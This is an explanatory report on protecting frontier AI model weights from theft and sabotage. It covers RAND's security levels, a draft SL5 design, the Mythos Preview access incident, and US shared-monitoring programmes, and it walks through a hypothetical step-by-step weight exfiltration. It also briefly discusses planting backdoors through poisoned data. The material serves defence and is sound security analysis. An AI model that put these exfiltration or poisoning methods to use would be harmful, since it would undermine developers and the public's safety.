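# Shared and government-provided security for the companies that hold frontier AI model weights

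## What has to be protected, and why each company struggles to do it alone

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day, the file runs to terabytes and is among the most valuable things its developer owns. Several companies hold such files, and the intelligence services of the strongest states have good reason to want them. Few of these companies could afford the defences that governments use to protect their own secrets, and no private company can lawfully buy some of those defences. The idea of shared security is that the companies could pay together for services that none can sustain alone, or governments could do some of the work for them.

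### What a thief gets, and from whom

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. It focuses on weights because they are so expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the stolen file. The developer can't filter or monitor use of the stolen copy or ban its users, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites Meta and the French company Mistral.

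A saboteur who can alter the training data or the weights may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers, or may wreck a rival's research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. Its main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research. At that point most of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the company, and a thief would gain something like a research staff.

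A rival who only wants a model's abilities can use distillation, which is cheaper than stealing the weights. The rival sends the model millions of questions and trains another model on the answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes such campaigns by DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies. Distillation gives rivals less reason to steal the weights, but possibly not for long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of a report by the developer of the Claude models, reports that the company expects theft of the weights to become comparatively more attractive as developers tighten customer checks and block distillation.

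The developer is rarely the only company holding a model's weights. Cloud companies own many of the data centres where developers train models and serve customers, and sometimes a separate organisation runs a model on its own premises. Each extra copy is another place to attack, so a developer's weights are at most as safe as its compute providers, as the online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues. Partners with early access to an unreleased model usually hold only a key or password that lets them send it requests, but that is still worth stealing, as Anthropic found in April 2026.

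All of this applies only to closed weights, including those of unreleased models from companies that publish other models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, guarding one copy achieves nothing, as RAND notes.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at model weights. Some are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software and stealing passwords. Others are methods of intelligence services, such as bribing an employee, sending an agent to apply for a job, or reading a machine's secrets from its electromagnetic emissions. The physical access category also includes military takeover. Spending on defenses against one vector does not make up for neglecting another, because an attacker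 needs only one that works.

The researchers then sorted attackers by resources into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defined a matching security level for each. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
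| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights even while in use; four layers |
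| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence; eight layers |

The working definition of an SL5 attacker, which Thiergart and colleagues repeat, is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of anything public and access that a state has built up over decades. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker and feasible for the top two. A company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered these eight.

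The hardware limit on outgoing data, which works because the weights file is so large, shows how SL4 differs in kind from SL3. For example, suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the only link out of the room can carry at most one megabyte a second. Copying the file would fill the link for 23 days, which someone should notice, yet the same link could deliver about 250,000 tokens of text to customers every second. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version in May 2025 as one of more than 100 controls, though mainly to protect against non-state attackers. RAND's interviewees disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them useless and harmful to legitimate work.

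That disagreement is typical of the upper half of the scale. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed on details of SL3, and disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. The scale gives companies and officials a common language, but it is best read as organised expert opinion. Nobody has tested whether a system with every SL4 measure in place would stop an SL4 attacker.

### What SL5 would look like

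The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun turning the measures RAND listed into a specification. Security engineers from the AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists are taking part. The first revision, version 0.1, is a partial draft that covers only what a company must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Its scope is limited to these because the task force wants laboratories to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

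The design of Thiergart and colleagues has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet, where researchers and AI systems write code and run experiments. It may span several sites, joined by links that are encrypted by two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, the only places where machines touch the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Nobody can program interactively inside it. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to hold even if every other protection fails, and data too large to send within that limit has to leave on an encrypted disk.

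This last rule could hurt companies that train one model across distant data centres. Such training moves enormous volumes of data between sites and may prove infeasible under the limit, according to the paper that proposes it.

Under the draft, the buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence: unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio emissions, no wireless devices, and interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The chips are harder, because a company cannot simply order ones that meet the draft's requirements. The processor should protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around it, but on Nvidia's Blackwell generation part of that protection still depends on the host computer's main processor. Chip makers need years to change a design like this.

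The paper leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a top state, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. It also expresses doubt that a private company can vet its own staff well enough, and suggests that companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new law.

### Where the companies stood in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies sit at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments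 without access to the company's internal systems. If so, the rating is an informed guess that could be too low or too high, because outsiders can miss both undisclosed defences and weaknesses.

Anthropic's own account is better evidence, since a company gains little by understating its security. In the August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains outside the scope of its protections. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about; a chain combines several.) It added that no frontier developer is secure against these attackers. The report lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access, and redacts caveats on six of them without showing which six. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard Anthropic set itself, which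 does cover state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes tailored operations, which SL4 and SL5 are meant to address.

So the guess and the admission point the same way for Anthropic. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner.

An episode in April 2026 showed how much an AI company's security depends on its suppliers. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and restricted it to more than 40 companies, which were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft and Google among them. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic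 contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group backed its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and that a source said the members had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity reached beyond the contractor's environment.

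Anthropic's August report probably describes the same event, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which relays the passage, does not connect the two accounts. According to the report, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took the weights.

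Anthropic could cut the intruders off because they were using a model on its machines, but it could not have stopped someone with a copy of the weights from running them elsewhere. The incident is weak evidence about SL4 or SL5, because no state was involved and no weights were stolen. But it does count against any plan that secures only the developer's own buildings. Curious amateurs with a friend at a contractor reached the company's most restricted model on the day it was announced, and the company's own monitoring did not catch them.

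### Why a company alone does too little

Economists would recognise two market failures here. One is an externality, a harm that falls on people who have no part in the decision. If a state steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks or weapons research, most of the victims are not the developer's shareholders. The developer keeps its own copy and can still sell access to it.

In an invented example, a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a new security measure would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. The measure is worth $100 million to the company (5% of $2 billion) and $1.1 billion to the world as a whole (5% of $22 billion). If it costs $400 million, a company that considers only its own losses will not buy it, although the world would be far better off if it did. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national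 security adviser, made a similar complaint in December 2026, that the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about risk.

The other failure comes from competition. High security is expensive, and it slows research. Researchers wait for code reviews, lose convenient tools and cannot move data freely, and RAND's team expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of this sort than SL3. A company that makes these sacrifices alone falls behind its rivals. Its sacrifices also protect the public less than they appear to, because a thief can target the least protected company with a comparable model.

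Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The version in force from July 2026 drops that commitment, citing a "collective action problem", and separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security roughly at SL4, for models that could automate AI research, appears only among the recommendations. The company itself promises ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its internal AI development. A sceptic may call the collective action problem a convenient excuse, but the policy still shows that a leading developer will not promise SL4 alone.

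Companies already have strong reasons to guard their weights, which are expensive and which competitors would love to have. A public theft would also embarrass a company before its customers and investors. Anthropic installed its hundred-odd controls without being ordered to. But acting in their own interest, the companies have reached only about SL3, the level meant for criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled staff, who are the thieves most likely to hurt a company's own business. The shortfall begins above that level, where more of the harm from a theft would fall on others. This fits the externality argument well but doesn't prove it, since SL4 is also much harder to build.

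Companies that share a security service each pay less for it, and sharing also eases the shortage of people with experience defending against intelligence agencies. But it does little about the speed companies lose to security restrictions unless rivals accept the same restrictions together.

### Whether anyone can keep a file from a top state

The goal itself may be unattainable. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not then possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Some of their interviewees thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought SL3 measures would stop everyone. Past breaches support the more pessimistic view. American intelligence agencies have lost their own hacking tools, and Iran's nuclear programme suffered a severe breach, though both had far more practice at secrecy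 than an AI company has. Most advanced intrusions also go undetected for years, so the known cases understate the problem.

The risk of theft also builds up over time. If a determined state has a 10% chance of success each year, again an invented figure, its chance over five years is 41%. Model weights in daily use are harder to protect than a file locked in storage, because thousands of machines must read them to answer customers. The SL5 draft avoids part of this difficulty by covering development, training and internal use but not public service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* does address running models, and concludes that builders could start now with proven technology. These data centers would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which suits a national security agency much better than a consumer chatbot.

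The techniques used to build the models can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 attack vectors against them, and a person can give away some of these techniques in a short conversation. A state that learns the techniques and has enough chips can train its own model without stealing the weights.

These doubts weaken the case for SL5 as a guarantee much more than the case for better security. A frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long, so a defence that delays theft by a year or two protects the weights when their theft would be most dangerous. A defence that forces a state to mount a billion-dollar operation for each theft also limits how many it can attempt.

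### Services and rules

Outside help for the companies comes in three forms, which discussions often blur. In a pooled service, several weight holders jointly pay for a shared security function, such as one team of analysts who watch all their networks. In a government-provided service, a state agency performs the function, usually free of charge, as when an intelligence service warns a company about a spy. Under government rules, the state orders companies to reach some standard and leaves the work to them. Neuberger's view that the companies should be required to do more is a call for such rules.

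Rules give a company a reason to improve its security, while services help it do so. An order to reach SL5 would fail if no company can lawfully run the background checks that SL5 requires. A free service helps only the companies that use it, and a company that fears delay more than theft may turn it down.

Six services could be pooled or supplied by government: shared monitoring and incident response, threat intelligence and counterintelligence, testing by government attack teams, staff vetting, facility clearances, and shared secure data centres. Several of them address a gap that the SL5 draft or RAND's team identified. Staff vetting is the clearest case, since governments hold records on people that employers may not see. Testing against a state-level attacker requires people who have done that kind of work, most of whom learned it in government. Data centres are the most expensive of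 the six, and the proposals for them go as far as government-owned SL5 sites.

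## Shared monitoring and incident response

To steal weights over a network, an attacker has to sign in somewhere, run programs, read a very large file and send it out, and most of these steps leave records. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that search those records for signs of an intruder. In a shared arrangement, a centre outside the AI lab does some of the searching, or a government gives the lab a better list of things to search for. American agencies have tried both, and auditors who looked closely at a few of the programmes found mostly discouraging results.

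### From log line to locked account

A computer can record in a log each time someone signs in, a program starts, an account gains new permissions or the machine looks up an internet address. Cloud storage can log every read of a file. Software on each machine sends these records to a central store, which converts them to one format and aligns their timestamps so that an analyst can follow a single account from a laptop to a storage server. Analysts can search only for events that the machines recorded, so a company's choice of which logs to switch on matters a great deal.

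Large companies collect billions of log lines a day, far more than people can read, so software checks them against rules and raises an alert when something matches. Some rules look for a signature, a known trace of an attacker such as a string of malicious code. Others look for departures from a baseline of normal behaviour. GAO's *Information Security* (2016), an audit of federal network defences by the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes signatures as the simplest method, effective against known threats, and baselines as better at catching attacks nobody has seen before.

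Baselines tend to produce more false alarms, but even an excellent rule can produce many. If a lab records two billion events a day and a rule wrongly flags one in ten million, it will produce 200 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, these would take 50 hours to review, or about six analysts' shifts.

Most of the work in a security operations center (SOC) is sorting alerts. An analyst checks each one for ordinary explanations, such as an employee who often works at night, a team that is moving its files, or a machine that was just updated. The analyst closes most alerts at this stage and passes the rest to a more experienced investigator, who pulls further records and looks for the same trace on other machines. If the investigator concludes that an intruder is inside, the alert becomes an incident and someone takes charge of it.

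Companies usually decide in advance who may shut off or disconnect which systems during an incident. They might let software cancel a suspicious sign-in automatically and let an analyst isolate a laptop. But cutting the link between a training cluster and its storage can halt a job on thousands of chips, so most companies would want a senior person to make that decision, even at night. An analyst at an outside centre does not know how valuable the job is or what else the disconnection would break, and can only phone the lab unless the lab has agreed otherwise.

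### How much each design takes from its members

The shared programmes differ mainly in what leaves the member's network and who gets to see it.

| Design | What leaves the member's network | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government indicators go to the company or its internet provider | Nothing by default; members may agree to limited, anonymised reports | The provider, which carries the traffic anyway | Defense Industrial Base pilot; Enhanced Cybersecurity Services |
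| Government sensors watch the network edge | Records of traffic that crosses the boundary, sometimes with contents | The government agency | EINSTEIN |
| A joint centre receives members' own logs | Whatever members agree to send, up to internal sign-ins and file reads | The centre's analysts and any government partners | CRISP, in part; the US Justice Department's SOC service for other agencies |

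The further down the table a programme is, the more its analysts could in principle notice, and the less willing companies have been to join. The best public evidence comes from the two designs that collect the least data from companies.

### Secret indicators for defence companies

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, watches foreign hackers and collects traces of their activity that private companies may lack. In 2011 the Pentagon's Defense Industrial Base pilot tested whether those traces could protect its contractors. NSA supplied secret signatures to internet carriers. According to ExecutiveGov, the carriers screened email sent to the contractors, quarantined messages that matched, and redirected traffic bound for malicious sites. Between 17 and 20 companies took part, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon.

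About halfway through the 90-day pilot, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn announced that it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. Carnegie Mellon University's later evaluation for the Pentagon was much less favorable. It found that carriers and companies had detected 52 cases of malicious activity during the trial, and that only two of the detections came from NSA data the companies did not already have. The Pentagon had not published the study, but the *Washington Post* reported these figures, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012).

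Lynn and the evaluators may have been counting different things, since a single campaign can include hundreds of emails. But only the evaluators' figure, two out of 52 (4%), measures what the secret data added.

The 4% figure may not apply directly to an AI lab. Some of the signatures were out of date by the time the carriers deployed them, which a better delivery system could fix. The participants also included the country's biggest weapons makers. Lockheed had disclosed in May 2011 that it had caught and stopped a serious attack on its network, according to Raw Story's *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012), and a company that can do that has less to gain. The evaluators thought companies with less mature defences could benefit more, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. An AI lab fits neither group well, because it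 has very good engineers but has not faced foreign intelligence services for long. The figure also gives every detection equal weight, though one of the two could have been the most dangerous intrusion of the 52.

The evaluators did settle one practical matter. Carriers could be trusted with NSA's secrets, and the government could help without monitoring private networks itself.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over the programme in 2013, renamed it Enhanced Cybersecurity Services and set out to offer it to all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure. A year later it had reached three of them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) counts 40 participating organisations and only two working providers, both inherited by DHS. Another 22 companies had signed agreements, but most lacked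 the required security, and vetting a company could take eight months. The vetting covered buildings, staff and system design because the threat indicators could be as secret as any information in government.

DHS shared a modest amount through this channel, sending out 50 to 60 indicators three times a week after analysts had reviewed each one by hand. One provider told the inspectors that some indicators repeated earlier ones and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS had no way to check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the programme.

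A business could apply to receive the indicators directly, to protect its own network, if it met the same security requirements as the carriers. This option would suit a large lab or cloud company because it would not have to route traffic through an outside provider, and its own engineers could run the indicators against internal logs that no carrier sees. DHS had not enrolled any new companies on these terms by 2014.

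By 2021 the programme offered three services through accredited providers: blocking of malicious site names, email filtering, and alerts drawn from traffic records. In its *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks, called the programme the only commercial product to use classified threat data. CISA has since moved its page on *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* to an archive of outdated material, with no date for the programme's end. CISA also runs an automated feed of threat indicators, but *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the DHS Office of Inspector General, reports that the agency had no final plan for continuing it.

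### Government sensors at the edge

EINSTEIN is the US government's system for monitoring connections between its civilian agencies and the internet. The first version, in 2003, recorded which addresses exchanged traffic and when. The second, from 2009, compared the traffic with signatures and alerted DHS when something matched. The third, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, began blocking malicious email and lookups of malicious sites in 2013. DHS had planned to place its own equipment at internet providers and screen every kind of traffic with classified indicators. That proved too expensive, so in 2012 DHS adopted the defence pilot's method and left the blocking to the providers.

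GAO's audit is the most detailed public account of how well such a system works. DHS had 228 sensors and more than 9,000 signatures, of which about 2,300 were active at any time. The auditors listed 489 vulnerabilities made public during 2014 in five common programs, including Java and Microsoft Office. EINSTEIN's signatures covered 29 of them, or 6%, to some degree.

That figure makes EINSTEIN look weaker than it was. Agencies also had commercial tools, often with more signatures, and DHS officials said EINSTEIN was meant to stop foreign states, which often use flaws that appear on no list. GAO's other test is therefore fairer. Auditors checked 12 advanced hacking groups or campaigns and found that EINSTEIN had reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four. But signatures can only match what defenders have already found, and EINSTEIN had no baselines of normal traffic. Officials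 conceded that they had no way to identify a zero-day before someone announced it. The system later missed the 2020 SolarWinds compromise.

The alerts were often unacknowledged or unhelpful. DHS had evidence of sending 74 notices to five agencies in one year. The agencies acknowledged 56 and judged 31 of them timely and useful. They called ten not timely or useful and seven false alarms, and said another seven had not come from EINSTEIN's detections. Two agencies complained that it took a lot of work to identify the machine a notice referred to, because DHS analysts did not have diagrams of their networks. DHS also had to use the same signatures at every sensor, regardless of what each agency was running. A centre with half a dozen member labs could fix both problems by learning each network and writing rules for it, but it would still miss new attack methods.

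DHS had spent $1.2 billion on the whole system by the end of the 2014 budget year and expected it to cost $5.7 billion through 2018. GAO said none of the department's measures showed whether it worked. According to FCW's *GAO report highlights Einstein shortcomings* (2016), Jeh Johnson, then head of DHS, replied that the newest version could draw on classified information, unlike commercial products. He also gave a figure for coverage, which does not show whether the system worked: the newest version now protected half the government, up from a fifth before hackers stole the personnel agency's records.

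CISA retired the second and third versions in 2024, though its *Protective DNS FAQ* (2024) dates the end of the blocking service to December 2023. The oldest part, which records traffic flows, is still running, and CISA uses it mainly to spot suspicious activity and to reconstruct what happened after an intrusion. Federal News Network (2023) reported that CISA had decided to move to commercial, unclassified services for blocking. CISA had earlier cited secret signatures as the reason to run its own system, but it ended up buying much of the replacement commercially.

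### Blocking known bad addresses

The main replacement is protective DNS. Before a computer contacts a site, it looks up the site's name in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). A protective service handles these lookups for its members and blocks any name on its list of malicious sites. The operator can see every name that members' machines look up, but not what they then send.

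CISA's *Protective Domain Name System Resolver Service Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that more than 104 agencies enrolled in under two years, much faster than EINSTEIN's blocking service spread. The harm the service prevents is harder to measure. GovCIO Media's *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks* has a billion threats in its headline but quotes the product's manager on "over 700 billion blocks". Even if reconciled, these numbers would be a poor measure of harm prevented, because an infected machine may try the same dead address thousands of times a day, and each attempt counts as a block.

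NSA runs something similar for private companies. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center gives defence contractors a free DNS filter, scans of their internet-facing systems and threat reports. To qualify, a company needs a Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information, so a lab that sells to the military would qualify. NSA publishes counts of companies enrolled and sites blocked, which also measure activity. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), to which contractors report intrusions, offers them a separate set of free services, described in its *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*.

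Britain came closer to measuring an effect. In 2017 its National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, introduced a package of free services called Active Cyber Defence, mostly for public bodies. The package included protective DNS, checks on email and website settings, and a team that asked hosting companies to take down fraudulent sites. According to the centre's review of the first year, Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.1% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017, although criminals may simply have moved their sites to other countries. In 2024 the centre announced that a second version would supply only what the market could not, and that it would try to hand successful services over to others within three years.

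A lab would lose little by joining such a service, which would protect it from some ordinary criminals. The service would probably help much less against a state that registers a new domain for each target.

### A joint centre for the power companies

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) is the closest American private industry has come to a joint centre. Electricity utilities send data from their network borders, in near real time, to the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Analysts there compare each utility's traffic with that of other utilities and with government intelligence, and the utilities receive the findings through the E-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing body. The data describe network traffic, so they do not show who opened which file. Slides from the E-ISAC describe the product as "Cyber Intelligence instead of Cyber Security",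 meaning that utilities receive the findings but are responsible for acting on them.

The programme was still on offer in 2026. E-ISAC (2026) promises to remove anything that identifies a member before sharing information more widely, unless the member agrees. Some utilities nonetheless worry about how well the E-ISAC is separated from the rest of NERC, which also enforces security rules on them, according to E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise*. Labs would probably share that worry if their monitoring centre were part of a regulator.

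CRISP is good evidence that competing companies will send network data to a common centre for years. It is much weaker evidence that sharing the data stops attackers, because there seems to be no public count of intrusions that CRISP caught and the utilities would have missed.

Government funding for all of these arrangements is unstable. The American budget request for 2027 would cut CyberSentry, which places intrusion sensors on the networks of infrastructure companies, by 75% and the system that combines CISA's threat data by 55%, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA says better technology will let it spend less on the sensors. The request would also end development of a programme of shared commercial services for infrastructure companies, which Congress had ordered in the 2023 budget year and CISA (2025) was still promoting. In its *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response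 FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests 16% less for its cybersecurity office but plans to expand a centre where power companies and intelligence agencies analyse threats together. The shared centre for state and local governments already lost its federal funding in autumn 2025 and asked members to start paying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. It would therefore be risky for a lab to dismiss its own analysts because a free service had replaced them.

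### One attempted theft, step by step

A hypothetical case shows where an outside centre could help. A lab has just finished training a model whose weights fill two terabytes. A foreign intelligence service wants to steal the weights and is also targeting a second lab.

On day 1 the attackers steal a sign-in token from an engineer at a contractor that serves both labs, and use it from a rented server. They used the same server against the second lab a week earlier. On day 4 they install a small program that contacts a newly registered domain every few hours. By day 12 they control a service account (an account used by software rather than a person) that copies finished models to the machines that test them, so it is authorized to read the weights. On the night of day 15 they use it to read the whole file, compress and encrypt a copy, and leave the copy in a temporary folder. From day 16 they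 send out 100 gigabytes a day to storage they have rented from the lab's own cloud provider, and they will finish on day 35.

| Trace | What an outside centre could make of it | What only the lab can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in from the rented server (day 1) | A match, if the second lab has reported the address or an intelligence service knows it | Whether the contractor's engineer had a reason to be there |
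| Regular contact with a new domain (day 4) | Nothing from a list of known domains; suspicious if the same pattern appears at both labs | Whether one of the lab's own tools behaves like this |
| New use of the service account (day 12) | A familiar method, if the centre receives sign-in logs | Which machines the account normally uses |
| Night-time read of the weights (day 15) | Very little | Whether any test was due to run |
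| 100 gigabytes a day to cloud storage (days 16 to 35) | Little, as the destination is a respectable company | Whether this machine ever sends data out |

A centre helps most with the rows at the top of the table. If the second lab noticed the server and reported it, the first could search its logs for the address on day 1 or 2, find the contractor's session and end it, two weeks before anyone touched the weights. Neither lab could have done this alone. It depends on the attackers reusing something, which careful ones try to avoid, but servers and domains are easier to change than habits. The same odd sequence of commands at two labs in one week is therefore a better clue than any address, though two labs that install the same software update will also produce matching sequences.

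By day 15 the outsiders no longer have an advantage. The account and its permissions are genuine, and it routinely reads weight files. The missing test reveals the misuse, and a fairly simple rule would catch it by raising an alert whenever this account reads weights and the job schedule shows no reason. The lab can write such a rule in an afternoon if it keeps both logs and connects them, but organisations often don't. PubKGroup reported in about 2018 that only 27% of American federal agencies could detect and investigate attempts to access large amounts of their data.

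If a lab sends 500 terabytes a day to customers, partners and backup sites, a theft of 100 gigabytes a day adds 0.02%, and nobody watching the total would notice. It would stand out at once in the traffic of the machine sending it, which normally sends nothing outside. The hardware limits of SL4 can prevent a transfer this fast. A link capped at one megabyte a second, for example, can carry only about 86 gigabytes a day.

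Because the cloud provider hosts both the lab's machines and the thieves' storage, it alone could connect the two accounts. The few cloud companies that already host several labs might be able to provide some of the monitoring that people hope to get from a new shared centre, and provide it sooner, if their contracts allowed it.

### The logs a lab would have to send

To find the early clues, a centre needs fairly harmless records: outside addresses that contacted the lab, domain names its machines looked up, sign-ins with the account names replaced by codes, and fingerprints of programs that ran. It does not need customers' conversations with the model. A rival could still learn something from these records, such as which suppliers a lab uses and when its staff are busiest, but most labs could probably accept that.

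Detecting the later clues would require labs to share much more. To catch the read on day 15, the centre would need the storage logs, the job schedule, a list of accounts that may touch weights, and enough explanation to interpret them. Anyone with this data could work out the names and sizes of unreleased models, when a training run ended, and which employees can access the weights. Labs would be giving that information to a body that their competitors also pay for. It would be just as useful to a spy, so a single store that held it for every lab would itself be a target.

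The centre can get some of the benefit of a central log store without building one by sending its searches to each lab to run on its own logs. A search might look for any account that signed in from a certain address and then used a certain tool within an hour. The lab returns only the matches. This is slower, and it relies on every lab keeping its logs for long enough, which should mean a year or more given how long advanced intruders go unnoticed. It also fails if a lab has a reason not to search thoroughly.

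Cross-checking needs at least two labs that take part properly, and voluntary schemes cannot guarantee that. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares four ways to improve security at AI companies. It rates self-regulation with voluntary collaboration, which includes intelligence-sharing, lowest for security. This approach helps only in particular areas, and only the companies that engage. In the invented case, the first lab loses its best chance if the second keeps its discovery quiet to avoid embarrassment.

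### Who acts on the alert

Suppose the lab's rule raises an alert on day 15, but an analyst mistakes it for a late test and closes it, and a colleague reopens it on day 20. By then 500 gigabytes, a quarter of the file, have gone. The lab should stop the transfer and disable the service account at once, and ask the cloud provider to freeze the storage receiving the data, because a quarter of the file is worth far less than the whole. Investigators often prefer to watch an intruder for a while, since cutting one connection warns the attackers and leaves their other footholds in place, but waiting makes little sense while weights are being copied out.

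Responders then begin the slower work of copying the affected machines' memory before anyone restarts them, tracing the intrusion back to the contractor, looking for other programs the attackers left behind, and replacing every password and key the attackers could have reached. A shared team would be useful because few labs have people who have removed a state intelligence service from a network, and a team that served several labs would get more practice. To help on the first night, the team would need to have, before any incident, an account on the lab's systems, a signed agreement and a network map, which the DHS analysts who sent EINSTEIN's notices did not have.

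In the Mythos Preview episode, Anthropic took 90 minutes to act on a tip about access that had lasted roughly two weeks. An earlier warning could have ended the access days sooner, while a faster response would have saved only minutes. When several labs use the same supplier, a lab that discovers a problem there should warn the others.

A lab could still let an outside centre take small actions on its behalf, such as blocking an address for all the centre's members at once or suspending a contractor's sign-in tokens across several labs, because a mistake would lose a few people a morning's work. The centre would need the lab's consent for anything that would stop a training run or cut off customers, so each lab would have to keep someone on duty who can give that consent.

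## Threat intelligence and counterintelligence support

Some of the most useful evidence of an attempted theft never appears on the victim's computers. For example, a foreign officer might ask for a particular model by name, a front company might buy into a supplier, or someone might offer an engineer a well-paid consulting job that requires little work. Logs don't record these events, so a monitoring centre can't find them. Governments sometimes learn of them and can share what they know as threat intelligence. They can also act on it through counterintelligence, which means finding and thwarting foreign spies, including any who work for the company.

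### What a state can find out

In the hypothetical theft that began with a contractor's stolen sign-in token, the lab's logs showed an unfamiliar address on day 1 and an unfamiliar domain on day 4. An intelligence service that could read the attackers' messages might have known months earlier which unit was assigned the theft, that it planned to get in through the contractor, and what tools it planned to use. The lab has no lawful way to learn this itself, because it can't break into the attackers' servers or force a bank, an airline or an email company to hand over records about a suspicious person.

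But a state learns these things only if its agencies are looking for them. An overworked analyst who hasn't been told to watch for interest in model weights may well pass over a remark about them. American intelligence agencies divide their effort according to a ranked list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government review where threats to AI labs rank on that list.

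The study sorts the information that agencies and labs could exchange into three levels.

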